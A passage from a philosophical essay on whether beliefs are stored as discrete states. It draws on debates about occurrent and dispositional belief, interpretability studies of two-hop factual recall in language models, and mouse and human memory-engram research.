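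O'Brien and Opie favour the first kind of explanation for similar results in the laboratory. In experiments on *dichotic listening*, people hear a different message in each ear and attend to only one. Two studies from the early 1970s found that words in the ignored ear influenced how people understood ambiguous sentences in the other, although the listeners could report little or nothing about the ignored message. O'Brien and Opie suspect that attention had briefly shifted to the ignored ear, and they point out that the effect disappeared in later experiments that controlled attention better. This criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people are conscious of every content active in them.

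Their theory is also hard to apply to language models. They hold that a stable activation pattern never represents more than one distinct content, but a single list of activations in a transformer can represent a man, his sport and the name before his. They also deny that a digital simulation of a network contains real activation patterns, since it only describes them in numbers. If they are right about this, a language model on an ordinary computer has no experiences, but we can still ask which of the contents it represents affect its answers.

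### The view that only occurrent beliefs exist

If thoughts do all the causing, we may not need standing beliefs at all. Two philosophers have argued for versions of the view that we don't, both in response to a puzzle about where the mind ends.

In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. Inga recalls that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, then Otto believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook serves him as memory serves her. Critics replied that by this standard a person with a phone would believe every number in an online directory.

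Brie Gertler avoids this result by limiting the mind to occurrent, conscious states and processes. Her view implies that Inga's stored information about the museum is not part of Inga's mind, even though it is in her head. Palermos proposes a less drastic view, *epistemic presentism*, on which we believe and know only what is occurrent now. On this view, neither Inga nor Otto believes anything about the museum until the information becomes active. Inga's stored information is a *disposition to believe*, which Palermos still counts as part of her mind. Unlike Gertler, he also allows unconscious occurrent beliefs.

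This seems to conflict with how we ordinarily talk, since we say that Harry still thinks plaid ties are hideous while he is asleep. Palermos compares the impression that we have beliefs all along to a visual illusion. If you look straight ahead and move a playing card in from the side, you can't tell its colour until it is fairly close to the centre of your view. Yet the whole scene seems to be in full colour, because you find colour wherever you look. In the same way, he suggests, we seem to have believed something all along because the answer comes as soon as we ask ourselves.

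He also argues that "dispositional belief" is a philosopher's term that ordinary people never use. That is true but proves little, since people do say that a sleeping child believes in Santa Claus. Palermos replies that such a sentence describes the child's habit of believing in Santa Claus whenever the subject comes up. But this reading doesn't fit some other things people say. If Henry stops thinking about his keys, we wouldn't say that he has stopped believing they are in the refrigerator, and we sharply distinguish no longer thinking about them from forgetting where they are.

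Palermos can describe the difference as keeping or losing a disposition to believe. Presentism would then give Ramsey and colleagues only part of what they wanted. There would still be beliefs, which a network with shared weights could have, but no standing ones. However, we could still ask a similar question about separate storage, namely whether Henry can lose one disposition to believe without losing others.

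Palermos also has to explain how information a person isn't thinking about can affect what they do. Someone who believes that eating animals is wrong, and that the dish in front of him is venison, may refuse it without thinking that venison comes from deer or that deer are animals. Palermos distinguishes three ways such stored information might matter. It might guide the refusal directly, as an occurrent belief does. It might form a background that gives the man's occurrent beliefs their content, so that thinking of the dish as venison partly consists in being committed to its being meat from an animal. Or it might only make some thoughts and actions more likely. Palermos accepts the second and third, and argues that a disposition to believe could do either just as well as a standing belief.

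He finds the first puzzling and asks how a belief that isn't occurring could guide action at that moment. Networks suggest an answer because their weights can turn the thought of venison directly into a refusal. But Palermos defines an occurrent belief as one that can guide action directly, whether or not the person is conscious of it. By that definition, any stored information that guided the refusal directly would count as occurrent, even if no activation pattern represented it. Bartlett's account of occurrent states as active states leads to a similar result if a weight counts as active whenever the network uses it. The claim that stored beliefs act only by becoming occurrent would then be true by definition. It is a substantive claim about networks only if "occurrent" means that some activation pattern represents the belief's content, and experiments can test that version.

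### Two-step questions in language models

A good test is a question that requires two stored facts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model that stores the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas could answer by first activating a representation of Texas, or it could get from Dallas to Austin without activating one.

For example, let Dallas be (1, 0), Oakland (0, 1), Texas (1, 1), California (1, −1), Austin (3, 1) and Sacramento (1, 3). The matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] turns each city into its state, and [[2, 1], [2, −1]] turns each state into its capital. A network that applies the two matrices in turn produces the pattern for Texas on the way from Dallas to Austin. Multiplying the second matrix by the first gives [[3, 1], [1, 3]], which turns Dallas into Austin and Oakland into Sacramento in one step. A network that uses only this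 combined matrix gives the same answers without ever representing Texas.

The two networks respond differently when we intervene. If we replace the pattern for Texas with the one for California halfway through the first network, it answers Sacramento. If we change its second matrix so that Texas leads to Houston, it answers Houston for every city in Texas. The one-step network has no record of the capital of Texas to change, so we would have to change the answer for each city separately.

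Jack Lindsey and colleagues performed the first kind of intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features that prompt the model to name a capital to produce the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model's stored information about Dallas affected the answer at least partly by producing an active representation of Texas, which then helped produce the answer. This is the clearest evidence for the two-level view, because changing the intermediate thought changed the conclusion to match.

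They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which worked alongside the route through Texas. This may not be evidence that stored beliefs can act without becoming occurrent, because the direct route could be like the one-step network, in which no belief about the capital of Texas is at work. The model's training data probably included many texts that mention Dallas and Austin together, so the model could have learned a direct association between them.

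To support the objection, one would need a case in which the stored fact about Texas affects the answer while no representation of Texas is active. Researchers could look for questions that a model answers without any sign of the intermediate step. If the Dallas question were one of them, they could change the model's stored capital of Texas and ask the question again. If the answer changed, the stored fact would have acted without becoming a thought, unless the researchers had failed to detect the thought. If the answer stayed the same, the model would have used a shortcut. The studies of ripple effects made many such changes but did not check whether the intermediate step was active.

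Models differ in how often they take the step. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Sohee Yang and colleagues studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They measured whether the description made a model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall brought its answer closer to the one it gave when asked about him by name. They found signs of both steps in more than 80% of prompts for some types of question, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first step. The models often activated the intermediate name without clearly using it, which is another reason not to infer that a thought played a part just because it was active.

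In a second study that year, Yang and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, to rule out shortcuts. They considered only cases in which a model knew both facts separately. The best models combined the facts correctly about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. Models also represented the intermediate answer more often in the kinds of question they did well on. This pattern would be hard to explain if stored facts could readily combine without becoming active.

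In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans tested this by training models on pairs of invented facts that could be combined to answer a question. When the two facts had appeared only in separate documents, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but they could answer if they first wrote out the intermediate step. Having both facts stored in the same weights was therefore not enough for the models to combine them.

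The order of a transformer's layers may explain some of these failures. If a model works out the intermediate answer in a late layer, it can't use a fact stored in an earlier one until it processes the next token. Writing the intermediate answer down sends it through all the layers again. This explanation fits the two-level view, because the stored fact has its effect once the intermediate answer is active at the layer that stores the fact. But it also means that a thinker can't always reason from a belief that has become occurrent. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rates may be quite different in current ones.

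## How discretely brains store memories

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like Network A, nobody has beliefs. Evidence about brains therefore bears directly on their argument. It also bears on the claim that a network lacks beliefs because its facts share weights. If people's knowledge is just as mixed together in their *synapses*, the connections between brain cells, then requiring physically separate storage would rule out human beliefs too.

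Neuroscientists call the lasting physical change that stores a particular memory an *engram*. They can now find some of the cells involved in a single memory and switch them on or off, though nearly always in mice or rats.

### Switching a memory on

Brain cells that have just been very active tend to switch on a gene called c-fos. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, used this gene to tag the cells that were active while a mouse learned something. They gave genetically modified mice a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein. A cell made the protein only if c-fos was on and the mouse's food did not contain a drug called doxycycline. The researchers removed the drug for two days to tag the cells active in that period. Blue light from an optical fibre in the brain then made the tagged cells fire.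 To silence tagged cells, researchers use a different protein, which stops a cell from firing while light shines on it.

Liu and colleagues gave mice foot shocks in one box while tagging active cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where any one environment activates only 2–4% of the main cells. Mice freeze when frightened, but in a second, harmless box these mice froze very little until light activated the tagged cells. They then froze about 15% of the time. This rose to about 25% when the researchers tagged fewer irrelevant cells, and to about 35% when they stimulated both sides of the brain. Mice typically freeze about 60% of the time in the box where they were shocked.

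The light had no such effect on mice that had explored the first box without being shocked. The effect was also absent when the researchers tagged the cells for one box and gave the shocks in another. The cells for two different boxes overlapped only as much as expected by chance. Memories of unrelated places are therefore nearly physically distinct in this part of the brain, and researchers can activate one without the other.

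Silencing gives similar results. According to the review *Engram neurons*, destroying or inhibiting the cells for one memory disrupts recall of that memory but leaves the animal able to learn new things. The method also works for memories that don't involve fear. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, mice whose tagged cells had been silenced explored a familiar object as much as a new one. These cells are only part of the engram, since *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* found cells for a single fear memory in many regions. A memory spread across regions can still be physically distinct, just as a file can be when it is scattered across a disk.

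### A memory that survived amnesia

In 2015 the same laboratory shocked mice and immediately gave them anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The next day, these mice froze much less in the shock box than untreated mice. But when the researchers shone light on the tagged cells, both groups froze equally. Without the light, the treated mice seemed to have forgotten again. The light could still bring the memory back eight days after training.

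The drug had prevented the tagged cells from developing stronger synapses than their neighbours. But tagged cells in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect to tagged cells in the next region, CA3, than to untagged ones. The review *What is memory?* suggests that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses make it retrievable.

If so, the mice had lost access to something they still stored, as language models often do after unlearning. A dispositionalist might still say that a mouse walking calmly around the box had mostly stopped believing the box was dangerous.

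### Fear that spreads between boxes

Shared cells can link memories that have little else in common. In *A shared neural ensemble links distinct contextual memories encoded close in time*, Cai, Aharoni and colleagues (2016) fitted mice with miniature microscopes and watched cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The mice explored box A, then box B a week later, and box C five hours after that. More cells were active in both B and C than in both A and C.

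Other mice explored the boxes on the same schedule and got a shock in C two days later. They then froze as much in B as in C, although they had never been shocked in B, and froze less in A. Older mice showed neither the extra overlap between B and C nor the spread of fear. When the researchers used a drug to activate the same group of cells during both visits, fear spread between the boxes in older mice too, so the overlap probably helps cause the link.

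This resembles crosstalk, because the mice's fear of B depended on when they had visited it. But it may not be an error. Places that a wild mouse visits on the same day are probably near each other, so danger in one may be a reason to avoid the other.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether the two memories had merged into one. They returned mice to either B or C every day for five days without shocking them. Only the mice returned to C became less afraid of C. The researchers conclude that the memories remained distinct. This is some evidence that the memories function separately, but the final test measured only fear of C, so it doesn't show that the mice returned to B had stopped fearing B. This kind of training also tends to add a memory that the box is safe without erasing the fear memory.

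### Silencing the cells two memories share

Yokose, Okubo-Suzuki and colleagues (2017), in *Overlapping memory trace indispensable for linking, but not recalling, individual memories*, asked what shared cells contribute. They first taught mice to avoid saccharin by making them ill after they drank it, and separately taught them that a tone meant a shock. They then played the tone whenever the mice drank saccharin, so that the mice would recall both memories together. The mice later froze after drinking saccharin alone, although it had never come with a shock.

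The researchers looked at the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in fear. Of the cells there that were active when the mice recalled either memory, 15.2% were active for both. The figure was 9.1% in mice that had drunk the saccharin without hearing the tone, and 8.2% in mice that had stayed in their cages.

The researchers then made the shared cells sensitive to light and used light to silence them. The mice froze much less after drinking saccharin, but they still avoided it and still froze at the tone. When the light was off, saccharin made them freeze again. Silencing the shared cells therefore suppressed the link between the two memories without preventing the mice from recalling either one.

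This result suggests that the two memories are largely separate physically, since each worked without the cells they had in common. It does not show that memories stored in the same cells can be separated, because the mice did not need the shared cells to recall either one. The silenced cells were also few, and a network that spreads each memory over many cells can often lose a few without an obvious effect.

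Another experiment in the same study makes the memories look less separate. Yokose and colleagues took mice that had linked the two memories by recalling them together, and put anisomycin into the amygdala just after the mice recalled the saccharin memory. This impaired both the saccharin memory and the fear of the tone, even though the researchers had not played the tone during the recall. In mice that had never recalled the two memories together, the drug impaired only the saccharin memory.

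The two memories may still have been stored separately. Saccharin now reminded the mice of the shock, so the drug may have disrupted both memories while both were active. Similarly, a person who always thinks of her sister when she hears about Lima still has separate beliefs about each.

### Weakening the synapses of one memory

*Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams* (Abdou, Shehata and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment closest to the question of how discretely brains store memories. The researchers taught mice that a 7 kHz tone meant a shock, and five hours later they did the same with a 2 kHz tone. JST (2018), the Japanese science agency that funded the work, explains that the two memories shared cells in the lateral amygdala but used different cells in the auditory cortex. Each memory therefore had its own synapses onto the shared cells.

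While training mice to fear a 7 kHz tone, the researchers made the active cells in the auditory cortex and in a relay station below it sensitive to light. They stopped this tagging before training the mice to fear a 2 kHz tone. Later they shone light on the tagged cells' endings in the amygdala in 900 very short pulses, one per second, a pattern that weakens synapses. The mice lost their fear of the 7 kHz tone but still feared the 2 kHz tone.

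Abdou and colleagues also erased memories with drugs. When they gave mice anisomycin alone after the mice recalled a tone, the mice forgot only partly, and light could still bring back the fear. When they added a peptide that makes cells break down more of their own material, the mice forgot completely, and light no longer brought back the fear. This makes the 2015 result less surprising, because anisomycin alone may not have weakened the synapses enough to erase the memory. The complete forgetting also counts against the idea that stronger synapses matter only for retrieval.

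The combined drugs erased the fear of one tone without affecting the linked fear of the other. Yokose and colleagues had found the opposite with anisomycin alone. The results may differ because the memories became linked in different ways. One group of mice had formed them close together in time, and the other had repeatedly recalled them together.

Abdou and colleagues removed one memory and kept the other, which supports functional distinctness. The memories were also physically distinct at the level of synapses, though they shared cells. In network terms, the two tones used different input units and the same receiving units, so each fact had its own column of weights, which is the simplest arrangement in a linear associative memory. The experiment does not show that the brain can separate memories that share all their synapses, as the capitals of France and Japan shared all four weights.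 Two tones closer in pitch would probably activate more of the same cortical cells and make a harder test.

### What learning does to synapses

*Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines* points out that tagging whole cells reveals little about which of their synapses learning has changed. Researchers have therefore begun to label or reconstruct individual synapses, but their results, taken together, are still inconclusive.

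For *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), Marco Uytiepo and colleagues used electron microscopes to reconstruct part of the mouse hippocampus. They found that cells active during learning had no strong preference for connecting with each other. These cells had formed more *multisynaptic boutons*, endings that each contact several synaptic sites, whether or not the receiving cells had also been active. However, *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* describes imaging in which CA3 and CA1 cells were already preferentially connected before they joined an engram, and learning added more synapses between them. In *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (2025), Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues found that such complex endings became rarer after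 fear conditioning.

If learning mainly adds synapses between the cells of one engram, each memory could have some synapses of its own. If learning mainly adds endings that also reach cells outside the engram, the same structure is more likely to serve several memories.

Martinez-Serra and colleagues also describe earlier evidence that young and old mice store equally good fear memories through different synaptic changes. The young mice strengthened existing kinds of synapse, while the old mice formed more sites that receive several inputs. This weakens Fodor's argument that believers must have something in common in their connection weights, because we would still say that both groups remember the box even though their synapses changed in different ways.

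### From a mouse's fear to a belief

Freezing at a tone is very different from believing that the butler is lying. The tone could trigger fear directly, without the mouse representing that a shock is coming. If so, Abdou and colleagues separated two learned reactions, and we might learn little from their result about how brains store facts that a person can combine, deny or report.

Memories of places are somewhat closer to beliefs. In the 2015 experiment, mice also avoided the part of a box where light activated the tagged cells, so the activation did more than make them freeze. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews experiments that created false memories. Researchers tagged the cells for a harmless box and activated them while the mice received shocks elsewhere. The mice later froze in the harmless box,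 so the tagged cells must have carried some information about that box that the mice could connect with something new.

But even a memory like this has several parts. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* separately tagged cells that were active before the shock, during the shock, while the mouse froze and while it moved. Only silencing the "shock" or "freezing" cells reduced the mouse's fear. Erasing a fear memory might therefore remove the mouse's fear but not its knowledge of the box. In a person, that would be like getting over a fear of dogs while still knowing that dogs bite.

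The mouse experiments show that brains can keep some learned associations apart, even in overlapping groups of cells. But we need evidence from people to know whether brains store thousands of related facts in the same way.

### Concept cells and lost knowledge

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy, which lets researchers record from single cells. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005) that a cell in one patient responded to various photographs of Jennifer Aniston but hardly responded to photographs of other people, animals or buildings. A cell in another patient responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name. Researchers now call such cells *concept cells*.

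These cells use a sparse code, but each one still responds to many concepts. The researchers could record from only a few cells and show a limited number of pictures, so if just one cell responded to Jennifer Aniston, they would almost certainly have missed it. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that if a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each of these cells responds to between 50 and 150 of them.

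Related concepts share more cells than unrelated ones. Emanuela De Falco and colleagues found in 2016 that when a cell responded to more than one picture, the pictures tended to show people or things the patient associated with each other. This overlap can form quickly. In a 2015 study, Matias Ison and colleagues showed patients pictures of a person at a landmark. Some cells that had fired only for the person then began to fire for the landmark too, sometimes after a single presentation.

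In a computer model by Chiara Gastaldi and colleagues (2021), two concepts had to share enough cells for one to reliably trigger recall of the other, but few enough that each could still be recalled on its own. If the brain works like this model, concepts that share cells can still be functionally distinct, as long as they don't share too many.

Concept cells are not beliefs, however. A cell for Jennifer Aniston might fire whether someone thinks that she is an actress or that she is late for lunch, so the problem of binding concepts into propositions arises here as it does for features in a language model.

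Brain damage can impair one kind of knowledge much more than others, but this doesn't show that the brain stores that kind separately. In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, J.B.R., who had recovered from a brain infection and could identify 90% of pictures of objects but only 6% of pictures of living things. In 1991 Martha Farah and James McClelland produced a similar pattern by damaging a network that had no separate store for living things. Its units represented either how things look or what they are for, and its knowledge of living things depended more on how they look.

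In *semantic dementia*, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge, people tend to lose what is distinctive about a thing before what it shares with others. Someone might call a zebra a horse, and later just an animal. We would expect this if similar things had overlapping representations, because knowledge of horses would also support what zebras share with them. It is much harder to explain if each fact has its own record and the disease destroys records at random.

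No known brain injury removes just one fact, but injuries are even less precise than unlearning methods. Ordinary forgetting is more precise, as when Henry forgets only where his keys are. Such forgetting shows that some beliefs are functionally distinct, but not whether each has its own synapses.

### A fast learner and a slow one

*Complementary learning systems* is the best-known explanation of how brains combine separate and overlapping storage. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set it out in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). They started from the trade-off behind catastrophic interference. Overlapping representations help a learner generalise, but they also let new learning disrupt old learning.

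They illustrated this with a network that had learned facts about eight plants and animals, including robins, canaries and salmon. They then taught it about penguins, which are birds but swim instead of flying. When they trained it only on penguins, it learned the new facts quickly but lost much of what it had learned about the other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, it learned the penguin facts slowly but kept the old ones.

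According to complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, in a sparse pattern that overlaps little with others. It then replays the experience many times, for example during sleep. The cortex learns a little from each replay, mixed in with everything else it is learning, until it can recall the information without the hippocampus. This would explain why people with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep older ones.

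Later evidence supports parts of this account. According to *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*, tagged cells in a mouse's dentate gyrus quickly grow extra *spines*, the small bumps where most synapses form, but lose them within two weeks. Tagged cells in the prefrontal cortex grow spines more gradually and keep them for at least two weeks. Blocking the output of the tagged dentate gyrus cells in the hippocampus prevents this growth in the cortex.

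The division of labour may be less neat in people. In *Consolidation Promotes the Emergence of Representational Overlap*, Tompary and Davachi (2017) used brain scans to follow people's memories over time. Activity patterns in both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex came to reflect what different memories had in common.

If the theory is roughly right, how separately the brain stores a belief depends partly on its age. Henry's new belief that his keys are in the refrigerator might have its own sparse pattern, while his old belief that dogs have fur is spread over connections that also store what he knows about cats and foxes. If beliefs had to be stored physically separately, Henry would have the belief about his keys but not the one about dogs. Under the same requirement, if he kept his keys in the refrigerator for years, he might stop believing they were there as the memory moved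 to his cortex, though nothing in folk psychology suggests that beliefs cease to exist as they become well established.

### Codes that drift

The set of cells that represents something also changes over time, which neuroscientists call *representational drift*. In a 2013 study, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed cells in the mouse hippocampus for weeks. Any two sessions in the same familiar place had only 15–25% of the active place-coding cells in common, yet the researchers could still use those shared cells to work out the mouse's location. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* reports substantial drift in a cortical region over seven days, although activity patterns for the same box remained more alike than those for different boxes.

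Drift makes it hard to identify a memory with a fixed set of active cells. A mouse might remember a box for a month while many of the cells that respond to it change. But drift is a change in activity, and the same synapses can produce different activity when an animal's alertness or behaviour changes, so drift does not show that the storage itself moves. Even so, someone who defends discrete beliefs should not say that a belief lasts only as long as the same cells represent it. Like Networks A and B, a brain can give the same answers before and after widespread changes.

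### Storage inside cells

Most of this research assumes what *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* calls the synaptic model. This model goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb and holds that an engram is a pattern of synaptic strengths. C. R. Gallistel, a cognitive scientist, thinks this model is mistaken. He and Adam Philip King argued in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) that animals must store numbers in a form they can read back and calculate with. A desert ant, for example, keeps track of how far and in which direction it has walked on a winding search for food, then runs straight home.

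Gallistel doubts that synapses can store such numbers, because many different experiences could leave a synapse with the same strength. He thinks they are more likely to be stored inside cells, perhaps in molecules such as RNA. If he is right, human memory may be much more like a computer's than like Network A's. Each belief could then have its own physical record, in which case the 1990 argument would not apply to people.

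However, the objection to single synapses doesn't rule out networks of them. In a linear associative memory, no single weight shows which numbers the network stores, but the right cue retrieves them exactly. Gallistel's best evidence comes from experiments such as one in 2014, in which Fredrik Johansson and colleagues stimulated the inputs to single cells in the cerebellums of ferrets. The cells learned to pause after a signal, with timing that matched the interval used in training. This suggests a cell can store a duration by itself, but a duration is much simpler than a fact about a hotel.

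*Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression* reports that changing the chemical marks at one gene, Arc, in engram cells reversibly controlled whether a mouse showed a memory. But Arc regulates changes in synapses, so the experiment may have controlled access to a memory that synapses store. It doesn't show that the cell's nucleus holds the memory's content.

### Whether memory traces have content

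Philosophers also dispute what brains store. According to the *causal theory of memory*, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher defended in 1966, remembering an event requires representing it accurately and having a trace, left by the event, that helps cause the later memory. On this theory, someone who completely forgot a childhood holiday and then learned about it from her brother doesn't remember it.

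Sarah Robins argues in *Representing the past* (2016) that this theory is incompatible with distributed traces. She thinks that if every event only adjusts connections that many other events have also adjusted, no trace links a particular event to a particular memory. If you had dinner at the same restaurant on two birthdays and now recall a waiter dropping a tray, the theory requires a fact about which dinner the memory came from, but a blended trace of both dinners doesn't seem to provide one. Ramsey and colleagues raised much the same problem about which of Clouseau's beliefs led to his conclusion.

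John Sutton has defended distributed traces since *Philosophy and Memory Traces* (1998). He thinks memories blend and change because the brain stores them in superposition, and that this blending is a normal part of remembering. In a later paper, Sutton and Gerard O'Brien reply to Robins that such traces can still carry content and connect a memory to its past. The example with capitals supports them on the connection to the past, since shared storage didn't erase the causal history of an answer. But where two cues overlap, the answer has more than one source, and that may be true of the waiter and his tray.

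In *The nature of memory traces* (2014), Felipe De Brigard favours treating a memory trace as a disposition. On this view, the brain keeps a tendency to produce a representation of the dinner when given the right cue, rather than a small picture or sentence about it. The content belongs primarily to the occurrent memory, and the trace has content only in the sense that it would produce that memory. This is close to the two-level view of belief, and it makes it seem unnecessary for the brain to store contents physically separately.

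*The hippocampal engram maps experience but not place* (2018) raises a similar doubt about the mouse experiments. It found that tagged cells in the hippocampus identified which environment a mouse was in but were poor guides to its exact position there, and it suggests that these cells serve as an index to the content of a memory. If so, each memory may have its own separate pattern in the hippocampus, like a card in a library catalogue, but the information those patterns point to could still be mixed together in the cortex.

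The dispute about causal history matters less for beliefs than for memories of events. Henry can believe that his keys are in the refrigerator without remembering who told him, or that Lima is in Peru after hearing it from dozens of people. He would still have these beliefs even if no trace led back to a single occasion.
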